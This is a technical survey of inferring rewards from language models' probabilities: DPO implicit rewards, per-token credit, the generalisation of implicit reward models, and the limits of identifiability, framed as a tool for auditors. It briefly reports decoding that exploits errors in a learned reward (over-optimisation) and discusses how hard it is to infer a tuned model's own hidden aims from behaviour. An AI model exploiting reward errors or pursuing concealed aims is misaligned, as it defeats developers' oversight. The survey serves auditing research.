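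Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for comparing two responses, C overtakes A only if 2/β exceeds ln(0.5/0.2), which requires β below about 2.18. Yang and colleagues use the same formula to criticise DPO. A model can reduce the DPO loss by favouring the preferred response more than the starting model did, even if it still writes the rejected one more often. Yang and colleagues call the set of such models the undesirable solution space, and add training constraints to keep models out of it.

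Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the starting model is this badly biased, which seems too strong. If there are enough human choices and they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at the target distribution, which is also the RLHF optimum. They acknowledge that the RLHF optimum prefers the rejected response in these cases. Their example is better understood as an objection to staying close to a bad starting model, and it applies to both methods. For reward inference, this is a reason to use the log-ratio rather than the tuned model's probabilities alone.

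Low implicit rewards can also mislead. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average implicit reward over the starting model's own responses equals −β KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. In the three-response example at β = 1, it is −0.327, even though no response has a negative reward. Many developers first train a model to imitate the preferred responses and then apply DPO to the same data. The preferred responses are then typical of the starting model, so DPO must make them less likely on average. In an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. The probability they lost went to responses outside the dataset, which no one had judged. Without the imitation stage, the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

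### Splitting the reward across tokens

Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes this sum as a dense stand-in for a reward model's score, one that needs no further labels. If each term were the reward that training gave for that token, an auditor could identify the exact words that the developer had rewarded.

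A token can have a nonzero implicit reward even if training never scored it on its own. Suppose that responses A, B and C are "No thanks", "Yes maybe" and "Yes please", each two tokens long, and that the reward depends only on the finished response. The starting model begins with "Yes" 50% of the time and, with β = 1, the tuned model does so 82.1% of the time. The implicit reward for "Yes" is therefore ln(0.821/0.5), or 0.496.

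Rafailov and colleagues show what each term contains:

β log [π(token) / π₀(token)] = reward paid at that token + value after it − value before it

Here both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. The value of an unfinished response is the best penalised score still available from that point. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the starting model might finish the response. This value is 1.027 before the first token. It rises to 1.523 after "Yes", because a bad ending is no longer possible, so the term for "Yes" is 0.496. The response then ends with "please" and receives the reward of 2, so the term for "please" is 2 − 1.523 = 0.477. The two terms add up to 0.973, the implicit reward of C.

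The term for "maybe" is 1 − 1.523 = −0.523, even though "Yes maybe" earns a positive reward. It is negative because "maybe" was a worse continuation of "Yes" than expected. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called an advantage, and it measures how much better or worse a token was than what was otherwise expected from that point. A developer who gave a reward of 0.496 for "Yes" and 0.477 for "please" would have produced the same tuned model.

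The terms can still help to locate what matters in a response. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, using only comparisons between whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation for an entry-level job, and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the job to a management position. The per-token implicit rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

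In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues also searched for responses to which the DPO-trained model gave especially high probability. In theory, this is equivalent to searching for a high reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's preferred ones, and keeping five candidate continuations at each step instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of over-optimisation, which would mean that the learned reward contains errors that a wider search can exploit.

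### Ranking new responses

Researchers can also test an implicit reward on new pairs of responses where they already know which response is preferred. They check whether the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. The natural comparison is the separate reward model used in ordinary RLHF, called an explicit reward model in this context.

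Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained implicit and explicit reward models on one of three datasets of human or AI preferences, starting from three language models with two to seven billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two types did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit model's on average and 7% lower at worst.

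These gaps affected training. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model to label new responses, trained the language model on the labels, and repeated the process. After DPO alone, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of instruction following. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

The result is puzzling because the two types have so much in common. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, start both from the same language model and train them on the same comparisons with the same loss. The models differ only in how they compute a score. The explicit model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the whole response. The implicit model uses β times the log-ratio.

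Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out one proposed explanation, that the implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to do both, when recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, the log-ratio is 2.3. That is enough to distinguish it from a wrong answer whose probability hasn't changed, though the model will still practically never write the correct answer. The researchers tested this on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. The implicit model generated no correct routes, but it distinguished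 correct routes from incorrect ones with an accuracy of 0.993 on new examples, against 0.980 for the explicit model.

### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues' favoured explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.3, "Sure" 0.2, "No" 0.3 and "Nope" 0.2. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" multiplies the weight of "Yes" by e and divides the weight of "No" by e. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.615, 0.151, 0.083 and 0.151. "Sure" and "Nope" have both lost probability by the same factor, so both have an implicit reward of −0.28β, and the reward does not rank one above the other.

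An explicit model would probably do better. It probably represents "Yes" and "Sure" similarly because the words have similar meanings, so training that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for single-token responses, assuming that training doesn't change the internal representations. In this setting, the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 0.5, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are suitably arranged.

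On longer responses, the comparison can be less accurate than guessing. Phrases that would fit in the same place share a limited amount of probability, so making a preferred phrase more likely can make its paraphrase less likely, and making a rejected phrase less likely can make its paraphrase more likely. In one experiment, prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which training treated as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both types of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit model ranked them almost completely backwards, with an accuracy of about 0.02.

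With only eight different responses, that experiment made it easy to learn particular phrases. Razin and colleagues also trained on two realistic datasets, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
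| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The largest gap comes from the models trained on mathematics. The implicit models were right 97% of the time on their own dataset and barely better than chance on mathematics from elsewhere. But the implicit models trained on chat were better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, by 0.720 to 0.621, so sensitivity to wording cannot fully explain the results. Razin and colleagues leave this advantage unexplained. They ruled out two other explanations for the implicit models' weakness. Explicit models trained on the representations of every token in a response, rather than only the whole response, did not show the same weakness. Removing the starting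 model's probabilities from the implicit reward did not eliminate it either.

When an implicit reward in these tests ranks a paraphrase of agreement below one of disagreement, it is accurate about the tuned model, which did shift probability away from that paraphrase. The mistake is to treat this shift as evidence of what the labels favoured. An auditor can rely on the log-ratio to learn how the model changed, but should check whether the result holds under rewording before using it to infer what the developer rewarded. Models tuned by reinforcement learning may suffer less from this problem, since they produce many wordings during training and each gets its own score, but these experiments did not test that.

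### Reading a reward from any two models

The formula also works when neither model is a fine-tuned version of the other. For any two language models, it gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they compared the probabilities the two models gave to each of the roughly 85,500 tokens their vocabularies share.

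The plain log-ratio was a poor guide because of rare tokens. Suppose one model gives a meaningless fragment a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁸. The log-ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever write the fragment. If the probability of "Freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its log-ratio is only 1.6. A list of the tokens with the highest log-ratios is therefore mostly junk.

The researchers' remedy is to multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. Writing p and q for its probabilities under the first and second model, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

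½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

This gives "Freedom" a score of 0.48 and the fragment about 0.00000005. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every score, so the same list shows what each model favours relative to the other.

Christian and colleagues tested whether the score could find a known change by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer such prompts with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared eight scores on nine prompts held out of training. With the prompt formatted as in training, four of the scores, including the mixture-weighted one but not the plain log-ratio, put all ten words at the top. With different formatting, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a score that weights the log-ratio by q alone, and the researchers chose between the two on grounds of symmetry. The paper's main text somewhat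 overstates this result by describing the mixture-weighted score as better than all the others.

With this weighting, the score no longer measures the reward in the formula. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of another from 0.3 to 0.4. At β = 1, the implicit reward of the rare response is 2.0 higher, but its mixture-weighted score is only 0.013, compared with 0.101 for the common one. The score is good at finding visible changes in behaviour, but an auditor looking for something harmful that a model does once in a thousand responses would do better with the plain log-ratio and a way of removing junk.

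On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished a three-billion-parameter Llama model from the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. A formatting mark came last on the list, and "Love" came second to last. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was among the bottom two tokens. The gap between them generally grew with the size of the models. These comparisons cover only the first token of an answer, so the lists also contain fragments such as "Un" and "Cur", and they cannot show how the models would differ in a full paragraph about freedom.

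### Mistaking the starting model for a reward

The reward that Christian and colleagues compute is, as they say, a convenient description of how two separately trained models, Llama and Gemma, differ. Llama was not made by rewarding Gemma for saying "Freedom". But an auditor who used Gemma as the starting model for a tuned version of Llama would see the same pattern and might well report that the developer had rewarded talk of freedom.

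The size of this error is easy to work out. If the auditor uses the wrong starting model, π₁, instead of π₀, the implicit reward becomes

β log [π(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log [π₀(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

The last term has nothing to do with fine-tuning. In the three-response example at β = 1, suppose the auditor believes the starting probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The implicit rewards are then −0.11, −0.03 and 0.06. The true rewards of A and C differ by 2, but the auditor would infer a difference of only 0.17 and conclude that training had almost no effect.

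With the right starting model, the same comparison can separate an inherited habit from a rewarded one. For example, if GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins just as often before reinforcement learning as after it, the log-ratio would be about the same for answers with goblins as for similar answers without them. That would suggest that the reward did not cause the habit. A clear increase in goblin mentions would suggest that the reward, or an optimiser that had overshot, did. OpenAI could make this comparison, but an outsider would need access to the earlier model, which the company may never have released.

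Even a correct log-ratio can reflect pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from huge amounts of text. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and the reward model's scores can inherit the language model's tendencies. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built from Llama and others from Gemma, on 54 prompts about the best and worst things in the world. On prompts about the best things, those built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends".

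These reward models came from several developers, so differences in training data might have caused the disparity. The researchers therefore trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest early in training and then narrowed. It persisted with about 77,000 comparisons, and largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both others at that point. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed greatly, though an extra term in their training may have helped preserve the difference.

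Suppose a developer tunes a language model against a reward model built from Llama. If the reward model's scores favour "Freedom", tuning will make the language model more likely to produce that word, and the log-ratio will show the increase. An auditor could correctly conclude that the training reward favoured freedom, but not that the labelers did.

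## Which rewards can no amount of behaviour tell apart?

An auditor who used the wrong starting model can fix the mistake by getting the right one, but other uncertainty about the reward remains even with perfect data. A reward is identifiable if unlimited observation would single it out, and partly identifiable if observation narrows it down to a family of rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. For a tuned language model, this family is fairly small if the observer knows how training turned the reward into behaviour, but otherwise it contains every possible reward.

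### Behaviour without a penalty

The oldest results assume, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* does, that the agent maximises its reward. A constant reward is then consistent with any behaviour, because if every response has a reward of 5, every response is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add a less trivial family of rewards, each of which assigns some positive value to the action the agent takes and zero to the others.

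The constant reward fits the model's behaviour only because an agent can break ties in any way. If we know that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, then always answering C in the three-response example rules out a constant reward, since the model would sometimes have answered A and B too. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even then, behaviour reveals only which actions are best in each situation. In the example, we learn that C earns more than A and B, but not how much more.

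### What a known penalty reveals

With a KL penalty, a response's probability depends on how much better or worse it is than the alternatives, so behaviour also reveals the sizes of the gaps in reward. Skalse and colleagues show that human comparisons can similarly reveal more when the judges make mistakes. Perfect judges reveal only the order of the options, but if mistakes become more common as two options get closer in value, the error rate measures the gap.

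For a single response to a prompt, the exact result is short enough to prove here. Suppose that r and r′ are two rewards, and that training uses the same starting model and the same β for both. They have the same target distribution for prompt x if and only if

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

for every response y that the starting model can produce. The constant c(x) may vary between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt.

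Adding c(x) to every reward leaves the target unchanged, because dividing by Z(x) cancels it. Conversely, if r and r′ have the same target, their log-ratios are also the same, so subtracting the earlier formula for r from the one for r′ leaves β log Z′(x) − β log Z(x), where Z′(x) is the normalising constant under r′. This difference does not depend on y. When β is known, the two models' probabilities therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

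If the observer doesn't know β, they can't recover the reward's scale either, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1 have the same target as rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 at β = 0.1. If the developer used one β throughout, the unknown factor is the same for all prompts. It is also positive, so it doesn't change the ranking of responses. Outside knowledge can sometimes reveal the factor. For example, if an auditor knows that an automatic checker gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, and finds that the log-ratios of correct answers are higher by 10, then β must have been 0.1.

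The tuned model's behaviour puts no constraint on the rewards of responses that the starting model never produces, because zero times exp(r/β) is zero for any finite reward. A language model's own probabilities are never exactly zero, but developers can create zeros by blocking certain tokens or capping the length of a response. If the cap was 500 words, the tuned model's behaviour contains no information about the reward for a longer essay.

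### Moving credit between tokens

A model can also receive its reward in instalments as it writes a response. Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes, in which an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Take the earlier example in which "No thanks", "Yes maybe" and "Yes please" earn 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. One developer pays on completion. Another pays 2 as soon as the model writes "Yes" and takes some back if the ending disappoints:

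| Response | Paid on completion (first token, second token) | Paid in advance (first token, second token) |
|---|---|---|
| No thanks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Yes maybe | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Yes please | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

When the reward is given on completion, the best penalised score still available after "Yes" is 1.523, as before. When it is given in advance, that score is ln(0.6e⁻¹ + 0.4) = −0.477, where 0.6 and 0.4 are the starting model's probabilities for "maybe" and "please". Writing "Yes" is therefore worth 0 + 1.523 = 1.523 under the first developer's reward and 2 − 0.477 = 1.523 under the second's. Both models begin with "Yes" 82.1% of the time. After "Yes", "please" earns 1 more than "maybe" under either reward, so both models choose it 64.4% of the time. The first developer credits the two words of "Yes please" with (0, 2) and the second with (2, 0), but no test of the finished models could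 reveal which reward was used.

This works only because the second developer later takes back the reward given in advance. If "Yes" earned 2 and every second token earned 0, "Yes maybe" and "Yes please" would have the same total reward. The model would then follow "Yes" with "please" 40% of the time, as the starting model does, and an observer could spot the difference.

The general version is called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state s, with zero for finished responses. Then add

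γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount rate γ is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later, and it is 1 in the example. The potential there is 2 after "Yes" and 0 everywhere else. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change might do so unless one knows more about the environment.

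The total reward over a response is still identifiable up to the constant c(x), because the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. With γ = 1, a two-token response gains Φ(after first token) − Φ(prompt) at its first token and 0 − Φ(after first token) at its second. These sum to −Φ(prompt) whatever the response, so they only change c(x), and the same holds for longer responses. An auditor can therefore work out how much better "Yes please" scored than "Yes maybe", but not how the reward was divided between the words.

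### One free number for every state

Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without changing behaviour, and one might wonder whether there are others. Cao and colleagues answer this for agents that earn a bonus for unpredictability (entropy) instead of paying a penalty for leaving a starting model. Adding β log π₀ to the reward converts one problem into the other. In terms of the two models, their theorem is that for any function v of the state, the reward

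r(s,a) = β log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

leads to exactly the tuned model's behaviour. There is one such reward for each v, and there are no others. The function v is the best penalised score still available from each state, like the 1.523 above. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for per-token implicit rewards has the same terms, but here the values are unknown, and behaviour gives no direct information about them. To read each token's implicit reward as its true reward is to assume that v is the same everywhere. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods make this assumption tacitly, which amounts to treating the agent as short-sighted.

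They demonstrate the problem with a made-up task that has 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The five action probabilities in each state sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 40 independent numbers, which leaves one free number for each state. They fitted a reward to the agent's exact policy at γ = 0.95 from six random starting points. The fits reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but got the rewards wrong. Adding the policy of a second agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25 was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error.

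A second discount rate helps tell the rewards apart because it changes the value of receiving reward early. In the two-token example with γ = 0.5, any reward after the first token counts half. The model rewarded on completion then begins with "Yes" 68% of the time, and the model rewarded in advance 85% of the time. However, an auditor usually can't ask a developer to repeat a training run with a different discount rate, and the target distribution for whole responses corresponds to γ = 1.

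Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can also be enough if the same actions lead to sufficiently different states in each. Their proof requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, it can include potential shaping terms, which behaviour can't reveal in any environment with the same discount rate. In any case, writing text has only one environment, because adding "please" to "Yes" always produces "Yes please".

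Another of their results shows that a reward can be identified from behaviour over a limited number of steps if the rule for rewards stays the same over time. The result also requires that the agent could reach every state in the same number of steps. Text generation doesn't meet this condition because each token makes the text longer, so the model can never return to a shorter text.

One response is to choose a representative of the family instead of trying to find the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by least squares, and gives guarantees on how accurately one can estimate the representative from limited data. These guarantees don't make the representative any more likely to be the reward the developer used.

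### When the missing information matters

Skalse and colleagues prefer to describe the whole family and ask what someone wants to do with the reward. Ambiguity is harmless if every member of the family leads to the same answer. They find that most common sources of data are good enough for computing the best behaviour in the same environment. For a tuned language model, the consequences are:

| What remains unknown | Predicting the same model | Training another model on single responses | Comparing prompts |
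|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Rules out comparing reward levels |
| The overall scale | Harmless | Matters if one adds another reward | Relative sizes of gaps survive |
| Rewards of responses the starting model never gives | Harmless | Matters if the new model gives them | Rules out comparisons involving them |
| How credit divides between tokens | Harmless | Same target, but learning may differ | No further effect |

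Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer rewarded good answers about chemistry more than good answers about cooking. Rewards of 0 for bad answers and 1 for good ones on both topics lead to the same model as rewards of 0 and 1 for cooking and 10 and 11 for chemistry. The auditor can therefore compare only the gap between good and bad answers on each topic. If the reward was learned from human comparisons, those comparisons may not have determined anything more. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers chose between continuations of the same prompt, so their choices did not fix the constant added to all of the reward model's scores for that prompt. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons across different starting points would leave only one constant undetermined, shared by all the starting points.

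The unknown β often cancels in retraining. To apply the same reward to a new starting model π₁, a developer can use the implicit reward with the same β, which makes the new target proportional to π₁(y|x) × π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). In the three-response example, a new model with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would end up at 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78, exactly as with the true rewards. The reward's scale matters if the developer wants to add another reward, such as a bonus of 1 for brevity, which would dominate rewards between 0 and 0.2 but have little effect alongside rewards between 0 and 20.

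How a reward divides credit can affect the path training takes to the target. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that when an algorithm learns an estimate of each action's value, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates, chosen to match the potential. So two rewards with the same optimum can act like different starting points, and training that stops early might end in different places.

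The arbitrary constant can matter in conversations, because a model's reply influences the message it receives next. Suppose someone recovers a reward from a model tuned on single replies, and the constant happens to be 10 higher for messages that express thanks. If they then train a new model to maximise the total reward over a conversation, training will favour replies that elicit thanks, even if the original reward had nothing to do with gratitude.

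A reward can also depend on users' reactions, which vary by chance. Suppose users thank the model for a particular reply half the time. A reward of 1 for the reply has the same average as a reward of 2 given only when the user says thanks, so both lead to the same model. With friendlier users who say thanks 90% of the time, the averages are 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly could have any average in the new one. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the reply itself and not on what happens next.

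### When nobody knows how the reward became behaviour

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a "planner", and ask which combinations of planner and reward fit what an agent would do in every situation.

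Every reward fits the observed behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that behaviour. Two other absurd explanations also fit perfectly. The agent might always take the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Or it might always take the action with the lowest immediate reward, where the reward is -1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because these explanations already fit its behaviour in all of them.

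Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no valid explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

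They argue that the sensible explanation of a person is considerably longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture. A firmer result is that reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost no length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but the explanation would then be short only because of the choice of language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

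Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can judge each other's preferences because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. For a fine-tuned language model, knowledge of the training process can supply such assumptions. Fine-tuning is the planner, since it takes a reward and produces a model. If an observer knows the algorithm and training reached its target, the absurd explanations are ruled out and only the smaller ambiguities above remain. But training can miss its target, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with "1" and "2", and then the observer is assuming the wrong planner.

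Training a model to maximise r has the same result as training it to minimise −r. In the run where Ziegler and colleagues accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the log-ratio would have shown a strong preference for sexually explicit text. An auditor who assumed the code was correct would have concluded that the reward model gave such text high scores, when it gave very low ones. The auditor could have found this mistake by reading the training code, but not from the models' probabilities.

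Knowing the algorithm also doesn't help us infer what labelers valued from what they chose. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers would have made the same choices, and so produced the same reward model, whether they valued copying for its own sake or used it as a shortcut to accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full here, so distinguishing the two requires independent evidence about how the labelers worked.

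The same goes for the tuned model's own aims, if it has any. The training algorithm describes how developers produced the network, not how the network turns an aim into text. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside an agent might help. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls either way, but in the first case her algorithm computes the odds from the cards, and in the second it infers Bob's hand from his behaviour. To use this difference as evidence, an investigator has to know what each variable in the algorithm stands for. The variables in their example have helpful names, but the numbers inside a neural network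 don't.

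## Can the starting model be recovered as well?

An auditor who can query both the starting model and the tuned model can work out the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Many outsiders have only the tuned model. They can't infer both the reward and the starting model from it, because the target distribution is a product of the two and behaviour shows only the product. They need more information, such as the reward itself or several models tuned from the same start.

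### One tuned model, many explanations

Choose any function f(x,y). Multiply the starting model's probabilities by exp(−f/β) and add f to the reward. The two changes cancel:

π₀(y|x) exp(−f(x,y)/β) × exp([r(x,y) + f(x,y)]/β) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Rescaling the new starting probabilities so that they sum to one changes only Z(x), so the tuned model stays the same. Since f can take any value for any response, every starting model that gives each response some probability has a matching reward that explains the tuned model perfectly. Here are four explanations of the three-response example at β = 1, with A's reward set to zero in each:

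| Explanation | Starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Rewards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| All responses began equal | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0, 0.49, 1.08 |
| The starting model strongly favoured C | 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 | 0, −0.61, −1.69 |
| Training changed nothing | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0, 0, 0 |

All four explanations produce a tuned model with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, although the third reverses the order of the rewards. Observing more prompts doesn't help, because f can be different for every prompt. The question of whether GPT-5.5 inherited its goblins or was rewarded for them is an example of this problem.

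If an observer who knows nothing about the starting model assumes that all responses were equally likely at the start, the inferred rewards are in the right order here but only about half as large as they should be. They reproduce the tuned model only when combined with that incorrect starting model. If a developer applied them to the true starting model, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.316, 0.310 and 0.374, so C would be only slightly more common than A instead of three times as common.

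The cancellation also works in the other direction. If the observer knows the reward, then

π₀(y|x) is proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β)

In the example, this means multiplying the tuned probabilities by 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which gives 0.179, 0.107 and 0.072. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true starting probabilities. An observer could plausibly use this on a mathematics model whose developer has published the program that checked its answers, but would also need to know β. Someone who assumed β = 0.5 would conclude that the starting model gave A 78% of the time, B 17% and C 4%.

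A second tuned model can make it possible to recover both the reward and the starting model. Suppose a developer trains two models from the same start with the same reward, one at β = 1 and the other at β = 0.5. The second model's probabilities are 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. Dividing them by the first model's probabilities cancels the starting model and leaves exp(r) times a constant, so the logarithms of these ratios are 1 apart, like the true rewards. Squaring the first model's probabilities and dividing by the second's cancels the reward instead, and gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after rescaling and allowing for rounding. Developers rarely release such a pair, and the method requires both training runs to reach their targets.

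### Reading a reward from a single model

Several papers nevertheless derive a reward from one model's probabilities. If the starting model gave every response the same probability, the log-ratio is the tuned model's log-probability plus a constant, so a response's reward is β times its log-probability, up to a constant. If the starting model was not uniform, β times the log-probability equals r + β log π₀ instead of r, again up to a constant. The papers differ in how they divide this quantity among tokens and in how they train the model.

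Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, begin with a model trained in the ordinary way to predict the next token of human-written text. Such a network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Hao and colleagues treat the logit f(s,a) as the value of writing token a after text s, meaning its immediate reward plus the best reward still to come. Subtracting the future part leaves the reward:

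r(s,a) = f(s,a) − max f(s + a, a′), where the maximum is over the next token a′

Adding a constant to all the logits after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes these rewards. Hao and colleagues show that this change is harmless for training because it is a form of potential shaping. Over a whole response, the rewards add up to a constant for the prompt minus the sum of the gaps between the highest available logit and the chosen token's logit at each step. The response with the highest total reward is therefore the one that takes the model's most probable token at every step.

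They tested the induced reward by using it to train a model. They first fine-tuned T5-Base, a pretrained language model, on 60,000 exchanges from everyday dialogues, then ran reinforcement learning on a million lines from film subtitles, using the reward to score the model's replies. BLEU-2, which measures overlap with a reference reply in single words and pairs, rose from 8.96 to 11.02. Training the model on its own replies as if they were correct gave only 9.10. On paraphrasing, a related score rose only slightly, from 23.27 to 23.78.

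How the reward was divided between tokens affected training. When the same total reward was given at the end of each reply instead of token by token, BLEU-2 reached only 9.75.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the training itself. They adapt inverse soft Q-learning, which learns a value for each action from demonstrations and then derives the reward from the values. Their loss for each token of human-written text is

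−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. V(s) is the estimated value of the text so far, s′ is the text after adding the token, and the bracket is the implied reward in units of λ. The second term ties the probabilities to estimates of what comes later, and setting λ to zero restores ordinary training. The theory behind the loss assumes an entropy bonus and contains no starting model, so the starting model's log-probabilities become part of the reward, as Cao and colleagues' conversion shows.

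Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare with, so they checked whether responses with higher total rewards also did better on standard measures of quality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for summaries of Reddit posts when quality was scored by one measure of word overlap. It was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for correct answers to school mathematics problems. With ordinary training, all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

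These figures come from a version that was also trained on some of the model's own responses, to help it distinguish them from human text. The summary and translation measures score similarity to human references, so a reward trained to make this distinction should correlate with them to some extent. The result was weakest for mathematics, where the measure was whether the final answer was correct. The figures are encouraging evidence that the reward tracks something useful, but they can't show that it is the reward behind the demonstrations.

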